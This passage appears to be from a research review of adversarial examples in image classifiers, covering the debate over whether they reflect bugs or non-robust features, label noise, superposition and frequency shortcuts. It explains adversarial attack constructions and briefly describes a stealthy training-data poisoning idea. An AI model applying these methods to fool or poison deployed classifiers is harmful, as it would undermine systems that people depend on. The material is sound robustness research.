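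He also used a network trained on handwritten digits to label pictures of clothes, so a dress might be labelled "8". A second network, trained only on the clothes with these labels, classified 91.04 percent of real digits correctly.

Wallace explains this as distillation, in which one network learns from another's outputs. The labels came from a trained network, so they contain information about that network, and a second network can use them to partly reconstruct the first. On this view, the mislabelled adversarial examples work because their labels are also outputs of a trained network, and their success is not evidence of anything special about perturbations.

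Ilyas's group had two answers. The first was that their results hold even when the second network has a different architecture, so it cannot be copying the first network's weights and must be learning to use the same features, as their hypothesis predicts. If the first network's perturbations altered only features that were useless on new images, the second network would learn useless features and do badly. Second, they think a network trained on Wallace's unperturbed images also learns features that the first network uses. A half-trained network might call a horse on grass a "frog" because it associates green backgrounds with frogs. The label then teaches the second network that association, which is often correct.

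A half-trained network's mistakes are not arbitrary, and a dog that it labels "cat" may well look a bit like a cat. A new network trained on Wallace's images could therefore learn useful robust features as well as non-robust ones, whereas in the experiment with deterministic targets the robust features are only misleading.

Their second answer was that if distillation only required a large enough set of a network's own answers, any adversarial examples for that network should work as training data, but Nakkiran had made some that do not.

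### Perturbations that teach nothing

Nakkiran suspected that ordinary PGD adds useful features to images as a side effect. When an attacker perturbs an image of a dog so that a network classifies it as a plane, following the gradient may make the image slightly bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. He wanted perturbations that fooled one network without adding anything plane-like.

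He trained a target network f on CIFAR-10 and then ten more networks f₁, …, f₁₀ with the same ResNet-18 architecture and different random starting weights. For an image x with correct label y and target class t, his attack lowers the loss

L(f, x, t) + (1/10) Σᵢ L(fᵢ, x, y).

The first term is low when the target network f predicts t. The second is low when the other ten networks predict the correct class. A change that really is typical of planes will probably affect all eleven networks, so it lowers the first term but raises the second. Minimizing both terms together should therefore favor changes that are specific to f. The attack is otherwise ordinary PGD.

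Nakkiran then measured how often the attack on f also made a newly trained network, not among the ten, predict the target class. He also repeated the experiment with deterministic targets, training a new network on the perturbed images with each label shifted to the next class. The perturbation budgets were 8/255 in L-infinity and 2.5 in L2.

| Attack | Fools the target network | Transfers to a new network | Accuracy after training on the perturbed images | Test images given the shifted label |
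|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L-infinity | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L-infinity | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

His perturbations fooled the target network almost every time but rarely fooled another network. The network trained on the perturbed images learned, as a person would, to call things that look like frogs "horse". So on ordinary images it gave the shifted label about three quarters of the time and the correct one almost never.

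The 2.5 percent accuracy does not by itself prove that the perturbations contain no useful features. The second term in the loss favors perturbations that make the ten networks more confident in the original class, so the attack may add non-robust features of that class. Those features would then help a network learn the shifted label. Random targets avoid this problem, because features of the original class no longer predict the label. Crawford and colleagues ran that version in 2026 with a similar attack, and accuracy fell from 62.0 to 11.3 percent, about the same as guessing. These perturbations seem to contain almost no useful features of the target class.

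Ilyas's group accepted Nakkiran's result and saw it as support for their account of transfer, since the perturbations from which models learned nothing also did not transfer. Nakkiran's dataset fell close to the trend line on the group's earlier plot of how well models learned from perturbations against how well the perturbations transferred.

Another of their replies was weaker. Nakkiran had described the features in PGD perturbations as leakage, and they objected that a small leak could not explain why their own network gave the correct label far more often than the shifted one (43.7 against 16.2 percent). In Nakkiran's replication, the two figures were much closer with L2 perturbations, and with L-infinity perturbations the network gave the shifted label more often. PGD perturbations contain useful features in all of these cases, but whether those features outweigh the visible content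 depends on the attack and the training.

### Vulnerability from wrong labels

Nakkiran also built a dataset that has no non-robust features in any ordinary sense. Its CIFAR-10-sized images are either all black or all white. Pixel values run from −1 to 1, each pixel has random noise of up to 0.1, and one label in ten is wrong. A linear classifier based on overall brightness withstands L-infinity perturbations of up to 0.9.

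He trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these squares until it matched 99.9 percent of the labels, including the wrong ones. A perturbation of 0.01 was then enough to change its prediction on almost every test image. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust. His explanation is that the network learns the sensible boundary first, and then has to make its output change very steeply to fit a few white squares labelled "black" among many labelled "white". Both kinds of noise are necessary. Without the pixel noise, squares with right and wrong labels would be identical, and no network could fit them all.

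Two white squares usually differ by nearly 0.2 in at least one pixel, which is 20 times the size of the perturbation, so the perturbed squares are not close copies of mislabelled training images. Fitting the wrong labels must therefore have damaged the network's behaviour on images well away from the mislabelled ones.

In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) looked for the same effect in more realistic data. When they gave random labels to some MNIST digits and trained a network to fit them, its errors under attack rose sharply, while its errors on ordinary digits rose much more slowly. They also found wrong labels already present in MNIST and CIFAR-10, which standard networks fitted but adversarially trained networks did not. When they randomised 15 percent of the MNIST labels, an adversarially trained network got 997 training images wrong, 994 of which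 had randomised labels.

But wrong labels are only part of the explanation, because Sanyal and colleagues found that removing them does not make a network robust. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, proved that any classifier that fits randomly wrong labels must become vulnerable once the training set is large enough. They cover the space of images with small balls, each with a radius of half the attack budget. With enough data, every well-populated ball contains a mislabelled training image, which an attacker can reach from anywhere else in the ball. But covering the space takes so many balls that, for MNIST with a budget of 0.2, the theorem requires more than 10⁷⁸⁴ training images, whereas networks show the effect with 50,000.

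No better theorem of this general kind is possible. Paleka and Sanyal also describe a problem in which a classifier can fit a huge number of wrong labels and still be robust. Any explanation of the real effect must therefore involve how networks learn or the particular data. Paleka and Sanyal also found that mistakes by human labellers do less harm than the same number of random ones, so experiments with random labels probably exaggerate how much labelling errors matter in ordinary datasets.

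### How common each kind is

By the end of the exchange, the two sides agreed on the main facts. Nakkiran summarized his view as "standard PGD finds features, but bugs are abundant as well". Ilyas's group said they had never meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, and they added a footnote to their paper citing his construction. They still maintained that fixing the bugs would not be enough, because a network that uses non-robust features will still be vulnerable.

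Nakkiran also warned that an attacker could exploit this result by perturbing every training image towards the next class and leaving the correct labels in place. Nobody looking at the training data would see anything wrong. But this is the deterministic dataset with the classes renamed, so a network trained on it should give the label of the previous class on 43.7 percent of ordinary test images.

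The exchange did not settle how often an ordinary attack finds each kind. Crawford and colleagues proposed a way to measure this. They train four more networks with the same architecture and training procedure as the one under attack, but with different random starting weights, and average their outputs. If f̃ is this average, x the original image and x_adv the adversarial example, their measure is

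JS_Δ = JS( f̃(x), f̃(x_adv) ) / ( average JS for ordinary pairs of images ),

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The ordinary pairs contain one image from the original class and one from the class that the attacker wants. A value near 1 means that, to the other networks, the perturbation made as much difference as replacing a frog with a horse. A value near 0 means that they barely noticed it, so the perturbation is probably a bug.

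The researchers tested the idea by applying random changes like those the network had seen in training, such as flips, crops, small rotations and colour shifts. After these changes, 95.1 percent of ordinary PGD examples still received the target label. Only 3.9 percent of the examples made to avoid transfer did, and 85.7 percent went back to the correct label. Bugs therefore seem to depend on an exact arrangement of pixels, while features, like real ears and wheels, survive some rearrangement.

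The measure counts whatever the networks have in common as a feature. Five networks with the same design and training images could share a flaw that has nothing to do with the classes, and the measure would count that flaw as a feature. It would also count a useful pattern as a bug if only one network had learned it. Crawford's group acknowledge that the method assumes separately trained networks learn similar features, and that features and bugs probably lie on a continuum.

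The table shows the percentage of successful PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 networks for which JS_Δ was below 0.10. The third column is for a network trained with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. A dash means the researchers give no figure for that budget.

| L-infinity budget | Standard network | SAM | Adversarially trained network |
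|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

Most successful attacks on a standard network are bugs when the budget is very small, but almost none are at the usual budget of 8/255. Crawford's group conclude that bugs often need a smaller perturbation than features do, and that PGD tends to find features once the budget is large enough. Bugs still exist at 8/255, where Nakkiran's attack found one for nearly every image, but PGD isn't designed to find them. Networks trained on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, showed the same trend, with the share of successful attacks that were bugs falling from 34.7 percent at 3/255 to 1.2 percent at 16/255.

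The high percentages for the adversarially trained network are a little misleading, because far fewer attacks on it succeed. At 8/255 it still classified 61.6 percent of images correctly, so bugs caused errors on at most 14 percent of all test images. For the standard network, bugs caused errors on more than a third of test images at only 3/255. Adversarial training thus seems to protect against both kinds of perturbation.

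SAM protects mainly against bugs. It raised accuracy under attack at 1/255 from 66.5 to 79.1 percent, and some researchers had taken gains like this as a sign that SAM teaches networks more robust features. To test that, Crawford's group measured the smallest L2 perturbation that fooled a network when the attacker could follow only the gradients of the other four networks, and so had to alter features the networks shared. The average was 0.38 for both the standard network and the SAM network, and 1.61 for the adversarially trained one, which suggests that SAM had removed many of the bugs but left the features as fragile as before.

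## Do non-robust features come from the data or from how networks learn?

Within the usual size limits, PGD perturbations contain patterns that can teach a new network to classify ordinary photographs. Researchers who accept this disagree about whether the patterns are properties of the photographs that any good learner would find, products of one particular training goal, or side effects of how a network stores what it has learned.

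### Features tied to one training goal

The 2019 experiments all used supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues asked whether non-robust features also help networks that learn without labels. They argue that a truly useful feature should help with many training goals. Otherwise it may be more like a backdoor, a meaningless pattern that someone plants in training images so that a network associates it with a label.

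They compared supervised learning with three self-supervised methods:

- Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same image, and different outputs for different images.
- Masked image modelling hides parts of an image and trains a network to fill them in.
- Diffusion models learn to remove random noise that the researchers have added to an image.

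For CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, they made a robust and a non-robust version of the training set, in the same way that Ilyas and colleagues made their robustified and control images. After self-supervised training on one version, they trained a linear classifier on the network's outputs, using the labels of that same version, and tested it on ordinary images. They divided the resulting accuracy by the accuracy that the same method reaches when it trains on the original images:

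| Dataset and method | Robust version | Non-robust version |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, contrastive | 0.791 | 0.433 |
| CIFAR-10, worst of the four methods | 0.791 | 0.307 |
| Tiny ImageNet, supervised | 0.880 | 0.645 |
| Tiny ImageNet, contrastive | 0.775 | 0.074 |
| Tiny ImageNet, diffusion | 0.861 | 0.141 |

Non-robust features taken from self-supervised networks did not carry over to other training methods either. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same, though they transferred well between three supervised networks with different architectures. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one training goal.

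The title of their paper claims more than this. Each image in the non-robust version still looks like the unrelated photograph it started from. A self-supervised network learns without labels, so it mostly learns to describe this visible content, which has nothing to do with the image's label. The noise in diffusion training and the altered copies in contrastive learning may also remove faint patterns. The linear classifier then has little information for predicting the label, even if the patterns are present in the images. The robust version doesn't have this problem, because its visible content matches its labels.

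The comparison with backdoors is also imperfect, because a planted pattern doesn't help a network classify untouched photographs, while non-robust features do. Even the 0.307 on CIFAR-10 is better than guessing if the same method gets more than a third of images right after training on the originals. So non-robust features are real in the sense that they predict labels in ordinary photographs, but networks seem to learn them only when trained on labels.

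Li and colleagues also tested how much robustness comes from the data alone. Standard supervised training on a robust version of CIFAR-10 gave 18.9 percent accuracy under AutoAttack at an L2 budget of 0.5, not far below what Ilyas and colleagues measured with PGD. Self-supervised training did much worse. On a robust version made with an L-infinity network, accuracy at a budget of 4/255 was 0.23 percent for contrastive learning and 2.73 percent for masked image modelling. The same images can therefore produce a partly robust network or an almost completely vulnerable one, depending on the training method.

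### What one network passes on to another

Theory gives another reason to separate what is in the data from what a network has learned. For a two-layer network and two classes, Kumano and colleagues derived the boundary that a second network learns from mislabelled adversarial examples. The sign of this score gives its answer for a new image z:

(1/Λ) Σₙ λₙ ŷₙ ⟨xₙ, z⟩ + (ε/c) · f(z).

Here ŷₙ is the wrong label (+1 or −1) given to training image xₙ, and ⟨xₙ, z⟩ measures how much that image resembles z. The weights λₙ are positive and sum to Λ, ε is the perturbation budget, c is a constant, and f(z) is the first network's score for z. The sum is what the second network learns from the visible images, and the last term is what it learns from the perturbations.

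With random labels, most of the sum cancels out. If z resembles all the training images a little, the last term outweighs the sum by a factor that grows as the square root of the number of images, and the second network gives the same answer as the first. But if z closely resembles just a few training images, their wrong labels can still determine the second network's answer. This result comes from the group's earlier theory, which makes unrealistic assumptions about the training images.

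The formula does not require the first network to have learned anything sensible. Kumano and colleagues demonstrated this by training the first network on images of random noise with labels chosen by coin flip, which it could only memorise. They then added its perturbations to fresh noise and trained a second network on the result. With 10,000 inputs per image and 10,000 noise images, the second network reproduced 99 percent of the coin-flip labels without having seen any of the original images. With 100 inputs per image it reproduced 63 percent, and without the perturbations it reproduced about half.

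*Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks* goes further, using networks with almost no training. It proves that a linear classifier can separate one-step perturbations by label when they are made from a two-layer network with random weights. A classifier's ability to fit the labels of perturbations is therefore not evidence that the data contain useful features. The CIFAR-10 result does provide such evidence, because the second network also classified photographs that neither network had trained on.

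### Parts of the same patterns

If the data do contain useful non-robust features, these could be of two kinds. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) calls them entangled features and artefacts. Robust features respond to large patterns that people recognise, such as the shape of a dog. Entangled features respond to small parts of those patterns, such as the texture of the dog's nose. Artefacts respond to something unrelated that happens to predict the label in a particular dataset. A perturbation that alters entangled features may look like noise, even though those features normally detect parts of real objects.

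To find out whether networks learn entangled features, they combined two of the 2019 methods. They trained networks on mislabelled adversarial examples, from which a network should learn only non-robust features. They then tested them on robustified images, in which only robust features should predict the label. If non-robust features were all artefacts, these networks should do no better than guessing, which on CIFAR-10 gives 10 percent. The last four columns show the L2 budget of the adversarially trained network that they used to make the test images:

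| Targets in training | Ordinary images | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.8% | 23.3% | 22.1% | 23.4% | 21.4% |
| Deterministic | 21.9% | 11.1% | 12.8% | 14.3% | 13.2% |

Leaked robust features could explain the first row but not the second, where relying on robust features should push accuracy below 10 percent. The excess over guessing is small, though too large to be chance in a test of 10,000 images. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, the deterministic networks scored between 21.8 and 24.4 percent on the same kinds of test image. Springer and colleagues compare this with 11.1 percent for guessing. That baseline may be too low if more than half of the test images are dogs, as in the original nine-class dataset.

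The test also depends on the robustified images containing no artefacts. This is doubtful, since networks trained on such images seem to go back to using non-robust features. Crawford and colleagues' explanation is close to the view of Springer's group, but this would also happen if adjusting the pixels had introduced artefacts.

Other results from Springer and colleagues support entanglement less directly. A standard network correctly classified 58.3 percent of test images built from another standard network's features, but 79.9 percent of those built from the features of a network adversarially trained at a budget of only 1/16. Targeted attacks with an L2 budget of 2 also transferred far better from a slightly robust network like this than from a standard one. If every network learned the same artefacts, standard networks should have been the better source. Springer's group suggest that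 a dog has many small parts that predict "dog" equally well, and that different networks learn different ones.

Networks tend to learn simple functions first, and once a few features predict the labels well, the loss is low and there is little gradient left for learning others. A network may therefore learn to recognize a dog by its nose and learn little about the rest of the animal. In *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, Li and Li (2024) proved a similar result for a two-layer network trained on artificial data that contain both robust and non-robust features. Standard training mainly learned the non-robust features, while adversarial training suppressed them and strengthened the robust ones. In that setting, the training method determines which of the features in the data the network uses.

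### Too many features in too few dimensions

The superposition account attributes adversarial vulnerability to how a network stores features. A layer with n numbers has at most n directions at right angles to one another. A network can store more than n features by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. This works well when few features are active in any one image, because overlapping features then rarely interfere with each other.

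Suppose that a layer with two dimensions stores three features in these directions:

fur = (1, 0), wheels = (0, 1), bricks = (−0.6, 0.8).

The network multiplies each direction by the strength of that feature in the image and adds up the results. To read a feature back, it projects the total onto that feature's direction. If the true strengths are f, w and b, it reads

fur: f − 0.6b
wheels: w + 0.8b.

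Bricks therefore lower the network's fur reading and raise its wheels reading. Suppose the network outputs "cat" when the fur reading is higher and "truck" when the wheels reading is higher. A cat in front of a brick wall, with f = 0.5 and b = 0.5, gives readings of 0.2 for fur and 0.4 for wheels, so the network classifies it as a truck. If such pictures are rare, these mistakes add little to the training loss.

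An attacker can exploit the overlap. Suppose an image has f = 0.5, w = 0.3 and no bricks. If the three features were at right angles, the attacker would have to make the wheels as strong as the fur, which would take an L2 change of 0.14 to the strengths. With the overlap, a change of 0.11 is enough. The attacker lowers fur to 0.445, raises wheels to 0.355 and adds 0.077 of bricks. The image still has clearly more fur than wheels, but the network's readings are 0.398 for fur and 0.417 for wheels, so it classifies the image as a truck. One unrelated feature reduces the required change only modestly, but with 100 of them, each interfering as much as bricks do, a change of 0.015 would be enough.

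Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, proved that the best L2 attack on a linear network of this kind changes each input in proportion to

v · (w_k − w_j),

where v is the direction of that input's feature, and w_j and w_k are the directions of the correct and the target class. In the example, this gives −1 for fur, 1 for wheels and 1.4 for bricks. They trained networks on artificial data with between 6 and 90 classes and a third as many dimensions. The perturbations that PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the predicted ones, where 1 means the same direction. When the networks had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples at all.

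The same experiments suggest why attacks transfer between networks. When the inputs were uncorrelated, networks with different random starting weights arranged their features differently, and only 5 percent of attacks transferred. Strong correlations in the data caused every network to arrange its features in nearly the same way, and 98 percent transferred. So the data matter even on this account, because they influence which features overlap.

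The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer just before the class scores of vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. When this layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, the overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack would change the scores of classes other than the correct one and the target, with a correlation of 0.89. For example, an attack that made the network classify a truck as a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the one for "horse". But this network classified only 58.7 percent of ordinary images correctly. With ten dimensions, accuracy rose to 89.3 percent and the correlation fell to 0.16. Overlap between the classes therefore explains little about the perturbation in the better classifier, though overlap between features in earlier layers could still matter.

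*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) suggests that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis used a toy model from Elhage et al. (2022) that compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and is trained to reconstruct them. The rarer the features are, the more of them the model stores. They trained 30 of these models and found that vulnerability generally rose with the number of features per dimension, but dipped where the models stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension, and interference between features was about half as strong in the adversarially trained models they examined.

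Nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in a real network, so experiments on a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet could only vary the network's robustness and measure how superposition changed. The measurements used sparse autoencoders, which are trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. This should be easier when there is less superposition, and it was easier for networks with stronger adversarial training. In the last stage of the network, ordinary images activated 126 dictionary entries on average and PGD examples activated 351, as one would expect if attacks work through many features at once. However, examples from one-step attacks activated only 128, about as many as ordinary images.

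These results also fit the non-robust features hypothesis. An adversarially trained network that does not use non-robust features has fewer features to store, so its activations should be easier to rebuild. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) argues for this link between the two accounts. Elimadi gave the same toy model 30 strong features (values up to 6.0) and 70 weak ones (values up to 0.2), which he called non-robust. Adversarial training dropped exactly those 70 features at all four sparsity levels he tried, while standard training dropped none at two of them.

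However, the set-up almost guarantees this outcome. The attack budget is a tenth of the average input length, or roughly 1, which is five times the largest value a weak feature can take. An attacker can therefore overwrite any weak feature completely, and the model loses very little by dropping it. The toy model also has no labels, so these features are not useful in the sense defined by Ilyas and colleagues. Elimadi acknowledges that his features only approximate the original definition.

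Evidence about the shape of networks also counts against the superposition account. If crowding makes networks vulnerable, deep networks with narrow layers should be less robust than shallow, wide ones of the same size and accuracy. Huang and colleagues found the opposite in 2022. One reply is that two networks with equally many neurons and the same features should have about the same amount of superposition, whatever their shape, but a narrow layer still has to pass on all the information about the image that later layers use, so it should be more crowded. The finding does not refute the superposition account, because deep and wide networks differ in other ways too, but it makes crowding less plausible as the main cause of vulnerability.

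### Telling the accounts apart

Simple examples show that fragile patterns in the data and superposition can each make a model vulnerable without the other. The earlier classifier with two measurements, one of them fragile, stores two features in two dimensions, so it has no superposition, but it is still easy to attack. In the artificial task of Stevinson and colleagues, each input is genuine evidence for its class, and attacks succeed only because the network has too few dimensions to store its features separately.

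For real networks, the most direct test would be to reduce superposition while keeping the images and labels the same. If superposition is the main cause, the network should become much more robust. If the cause is fragile patterns in the data, its robustness should change little. No one has yet found a way to control superposition in real networks, so this test can't be run yet.

An artefact of how one dataset was collected should stop predicting the label on photographs collected in another way, whereas an entangled feature, such as a dog's nose, should still predict it. Networks trained with deterministic targets did about as well on CIFAR-10.1 as on the original test set, which favours entangled features. This evidence is weak because CIFAR-10.1 was meant to match the original collection closely.

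Researchers could also look at which features a perturbation activates inside a network. If an attack turns a truck into a car through entangled features, it should mostly activate detectors for small parts of cars. If it works through interference, many of the activated features should be unrelated to cars. Gorton and Lewis counted the features that attacks activate in a ResNet-18, but did not report what those features detect.

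## Do networks classify ordinary images by detail that people cannot see?

The experiments so far used perturbed images to infer what networks rely on. If networks rely on patterns that people do not perceive, they should also do so when classifying ordinary photographs. Researchers have tested this mainly by filtering images and checking whether a network can still classify what is left.

### Early filtering experiments

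Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, asked how networks could be so accurate on new photographs and yet so easy to fool. They suspected that networks learn superficial regularities that training and test photographs share. To test this, they made two altered versions of CIFAR-10 in which people could still recognise the objects. A low-pass version kept roughly the lowest 37 percent of the frequencies. In the other version, a random tenth of the frequencies was missing, and it was the same tenth in every image. They trained a 200-layer convolutional network on each version and tested it on all of them:

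| Training images | Ordinary test images | Low-pass test images | Test images with random gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.78% | 76.63% | 88.74% |
| Low-pass | 93.65% | 92.93% | 82.91% |
| Random gaps | 93.53% | 65.81% | 94.10% |
| All three | 94.63% | 92.75% | 93.70% |

The ordinary network lost 18 percentage points of accuracy on low-pass images that people can recognise easily. A 92-layer network did about as badly, so extra depth helped little. On photographed house numbers, a much harsher low-pass filter lowered accuracy by only about 6 points.

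Jo and Bengio take these gaps as evidence that networks learn surface statistics rather than abstract concepts. But in the second row of the table, a network trained only on low-pass images scored 93.65 percent on ordinary ones, about one point less than a network trained on ordinary images, so the low frequencies must contain nearly everything the task requires. The ordinary network's errors on low-pass images could come from a reliance on fine detail, but they could also come from unfamiliar input, since a sharp cutoff leaves faint ripples around edges that were absent from its training images. Training on all three versions closed most of the gap. Jo and Bengio doubt that this taught the network anything deeper than surface statistics, and compare it with adversarial training, which does not protect against every kind of attack.

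### An argument that accuracy and robustness conflict

Haohan Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and split test images into a low-frequency part, which kept everything within a radius of 12 of the centre of the spectrum, and a high-frequency part with the rest. They show eight images that the network classified correctly from the original and from the high-frequency part, but misclassified from the low-frequency part. The high-frequency parts look almost black, while the low-frequency parts look much like the originals.

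From such cases they derive a conflict between accuracy and robustness. Write x for an image, x_l for its low-frequency part, f for the network and d for a distance between images. The argument has two assumptions:

- People perceive only x_l, whereas the network perceives the high frequencies too.
- For the network in question, there is at least one image with f(x) ≠ f(x_l).

The images x and x_l have the same correct label under the first assumption, because people cannot tell them apart. The network gives them different labels under the second, so at least one of those labels is wrong. If the network labels x correctly, it mislabels x_l, which is then a successful adversarial example for any attacker whose budget is larger than d(x, x_l). The network therefore can't be both accurate and robust on this image at such a budget.

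The logic is sound, but the conclusion concerns only one image. A network could fail on that image and still be accurate and robust on nearly all others. In a blog post about the work, *High-frequency component helps explain the generalization of convolutional neural networks*, Wang (2020) says that about 600 images show the striking pattern, which would be 6 percent of the CIFAR-10 test set if they all came from it.

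The condition on the budget is also hard to meet. If the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image have a standard deviation of 0.2, their squared deviations from the mean add up to 3,072 × 0.2² ≈ 123, while an L2 budget of 0.5 allows a squared change of only 0.25. The low-pass image lies within that budget only if the removed frequencies account for no more than 0.2 percent of the image's variation. If the 1/f² rule for photographs held exactly, the frequencies beyond a radius of 12 would account for about 12 percent, and the attacker would need a budget nearly eight times as large. The argument therefore has little bearing on the budgets that researchers normally use.

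If reliance on high frequencies were the main cause of vulnerability, a network that ignored them should be robust. Haohan Wang and colleagues tested this on the small filters in a network's first layer. Smooth filters, whose neighbouring weights are similar, respond weakly to fine detail, and the group noticed that adversarially trained networks have smoother filters than standard ones. They smoothed a standard network's filters by adding to each weight a multiple of its eight neighbours. With the strongest smoothing, accuracy under a PGD attack of about 8/255 rose from 0.3 to 8.6 percent, and accuracy on ordinary images fell from 85.6 to 63.1 percent. An adversarially trained network scored 40.3 percent under the same attack. Wang calls the improvement marginal and concludes that high frequencies are one of several causes of adversarial vulnerability. He also stresses that the group never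 claimed networks prefer high frequencies, only that ordinary training gives them no reason to ignore any.

### How much the high frequencies reveal

The same researchers trained networks on only the low or only the high frequencies of CIFAR-10 and tested them on ordinary images:

| Radius of the cutoff | Trained on low frequencies | Trained on high frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.67% | 20.02% |
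| 8 | 71.54% | 9.20% |
| 12 | 75.16% | 9.97% |
| 16 | 77.14% | 12.81% |

Guessing would give 10 percent accuracy. All of these networks classified at least 93 percent of their own training images correctly, so the ones trained on high frequencies did learn, but what they learned barely helped them classify ordinary photographs.

This is weaker evidence against the importance of high frequencies than it looks, because the test images also contained low frequencies, which these networks had never seen and which carry most of the energy in a photograph. The networks may have learned something valid about fine detail and still misclassified the images because of the low frequencies.

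Yin and colleagues avoided this problem by applying the same filter in training and in testing. Their ImageNet models reached more than 50 percent accuracy on high-pass images, where guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1 percent. These images look blank to people until someone increases their contrast. Under a severe low-pass filter, which left only blobs of colour, models still scored above 30 percent.

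Training and testing on the same filtered images measures how much a network *can* learn from a range of frequencies, and Yin's result shows that fine detail contains a lot of information about the label. It does not show that a network trained on whole photographs uses that information, because such a network can use easier patterns. Testing on ordinary images after filtered training measures whether the learned patterns still work when the other frequencies are restored. On CIFAR-10, patterns learned from high frequencies mostly did not work. Finding out what an ordinary network relies on requires filtering the images after ordinary training, as Jo and Bengio did, although the filter itself may also cause errors.

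Low frequencies are also informative. Yin's group trained an ImageNet model on only a central block of 45 by 45 low frequencies, about 4 percent of the total. It scored 70.8 percent on ordinary test images passed through the same filter, compared with 76.2 percent for a model that received all frequencies. Accuracy also fell much faster when they removed low frequencies than when they removed high ones. Different parts of the spectrum thus each seem to contain enough information to identify the label, so networks could be accurate while relying on quite different parts.

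To study what networks learn first, Haohan Wang and colleagues tested a network on low-pass versions of its training images during training. After one pass through the data, it correctly classified about 40 percent of the images filtered at a radius of 4, which leaves little more than a coloured blur. A network trained on randomly shuffled labels learned almost nothing from the same low frequencies and needed three times as many passes to fit its training data. The researchers suggest that networks start with low frequencies because these predict human labels best, and add high frequencies later to gain accuracy.

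Yin's group connect their high-pass result with the experiments on mislabelled images, and Ilyas's group welcomed it as consistent with their own findings. The result also supports the broader view that adversarial examples are the worst case of a familiar problem, in which a network relies on correlations in its training data and fails when a change in conditions breaks them. Small perturbations are only one such change, so training against them need not help with others. In Yin's tests on CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised average accuracy on images with one kind of random noise from 67.7 to 82.8 percent but lowered it on foggy images from 90.0 to 72.6 percent.

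### Frequency shortcuts

A network might rely on a small, scattered set of frequencies for each class, rather than on a whole range of high or low frequencies. *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (Shunxin Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) calls such a set a frequency shortcut if it is enough for the network to recognise the class.

The first experiments used artificial images with controlled frequencies. Each dataset had four classes, one of which contained frequencies from a single band. This was the lowest band in one dataset and the highest in another. The network always learned this class first. In classification, networks therefore start with whatever separates the classes most easily and have no fixed preference for low frequencies. In photographs, low frequencies usually, though not always, separate the classes most easily.

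The researchers then looked for shortcuts in ten ImageNet classes. For each class, they removed one frequency at a time from the images and recorded how much the network's loss rose. They kept the 5 percent of frequencies whose removal raised the loss most, deleted the rest, and tested the network again. A ResNet-18 still recognised 80 percent of the zebras, compared with 96 percent before filtering, but only 6 percent of the trailer trucks and none of the wagons. When images from the other classes were filtered to keep only the zebra frequencies, it labelled 12 percent of them "zebra".

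That second figure matters because a filter might make the network assign almost any image to one class, and a high score for that class would then mean little. The clearest example came from a network trained with extra images whose textures the researchers had replaced. On images reduced to its "Siamese cat" frequencies, it recognised 98 percent of the Siamese cats but also labelled 55 percent of the other images "Siamese cat".

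People can see some frequency shortcuts. The zebra shortcut corresponds to stripes, and the Siamese cat shortcut to a shape. But unlike people, the network can label an image "zebra" from stripes alone, and it confidently gave that label to a person in zebra-patterned clothes. To see whether it had learned the shape of a zebra, the researchers tested it on drawings, toys and paintings of horses. It labelled only 3 percent of them "zebra". The test is harsh, since a horse is not a zebra and the network had not been trained on drawings, but the average for the ten related classes was 37 percent.

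Testing each frequency separately is slow and can miss frequencies that matter only in combination. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, replaced this with a search in stages:

1. Divide the spectrum into large patches and draw many random selections, each containing 60 percent of the patches.
2. For each class, keep the selections on which the network's loss is lowest.
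3. Divide these into smaller patches and draw again.

Six stages leave about 0.6⁶, or 5 percent, of the frequencies. The search took 220 hours for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, whereas the researchers estimate the older method would have taken 8,500. On the ten-class problem, the new search found strong shortcuts for six classes, compared with two for the older method.

Repeated searches on CIFAR-10 sometimes found different sets of frequencies that produced similar-looking stripes. A shortcut is therefore better understood as a simple visual pattern that several sets of frequencies can produce, rather than as one particular set.

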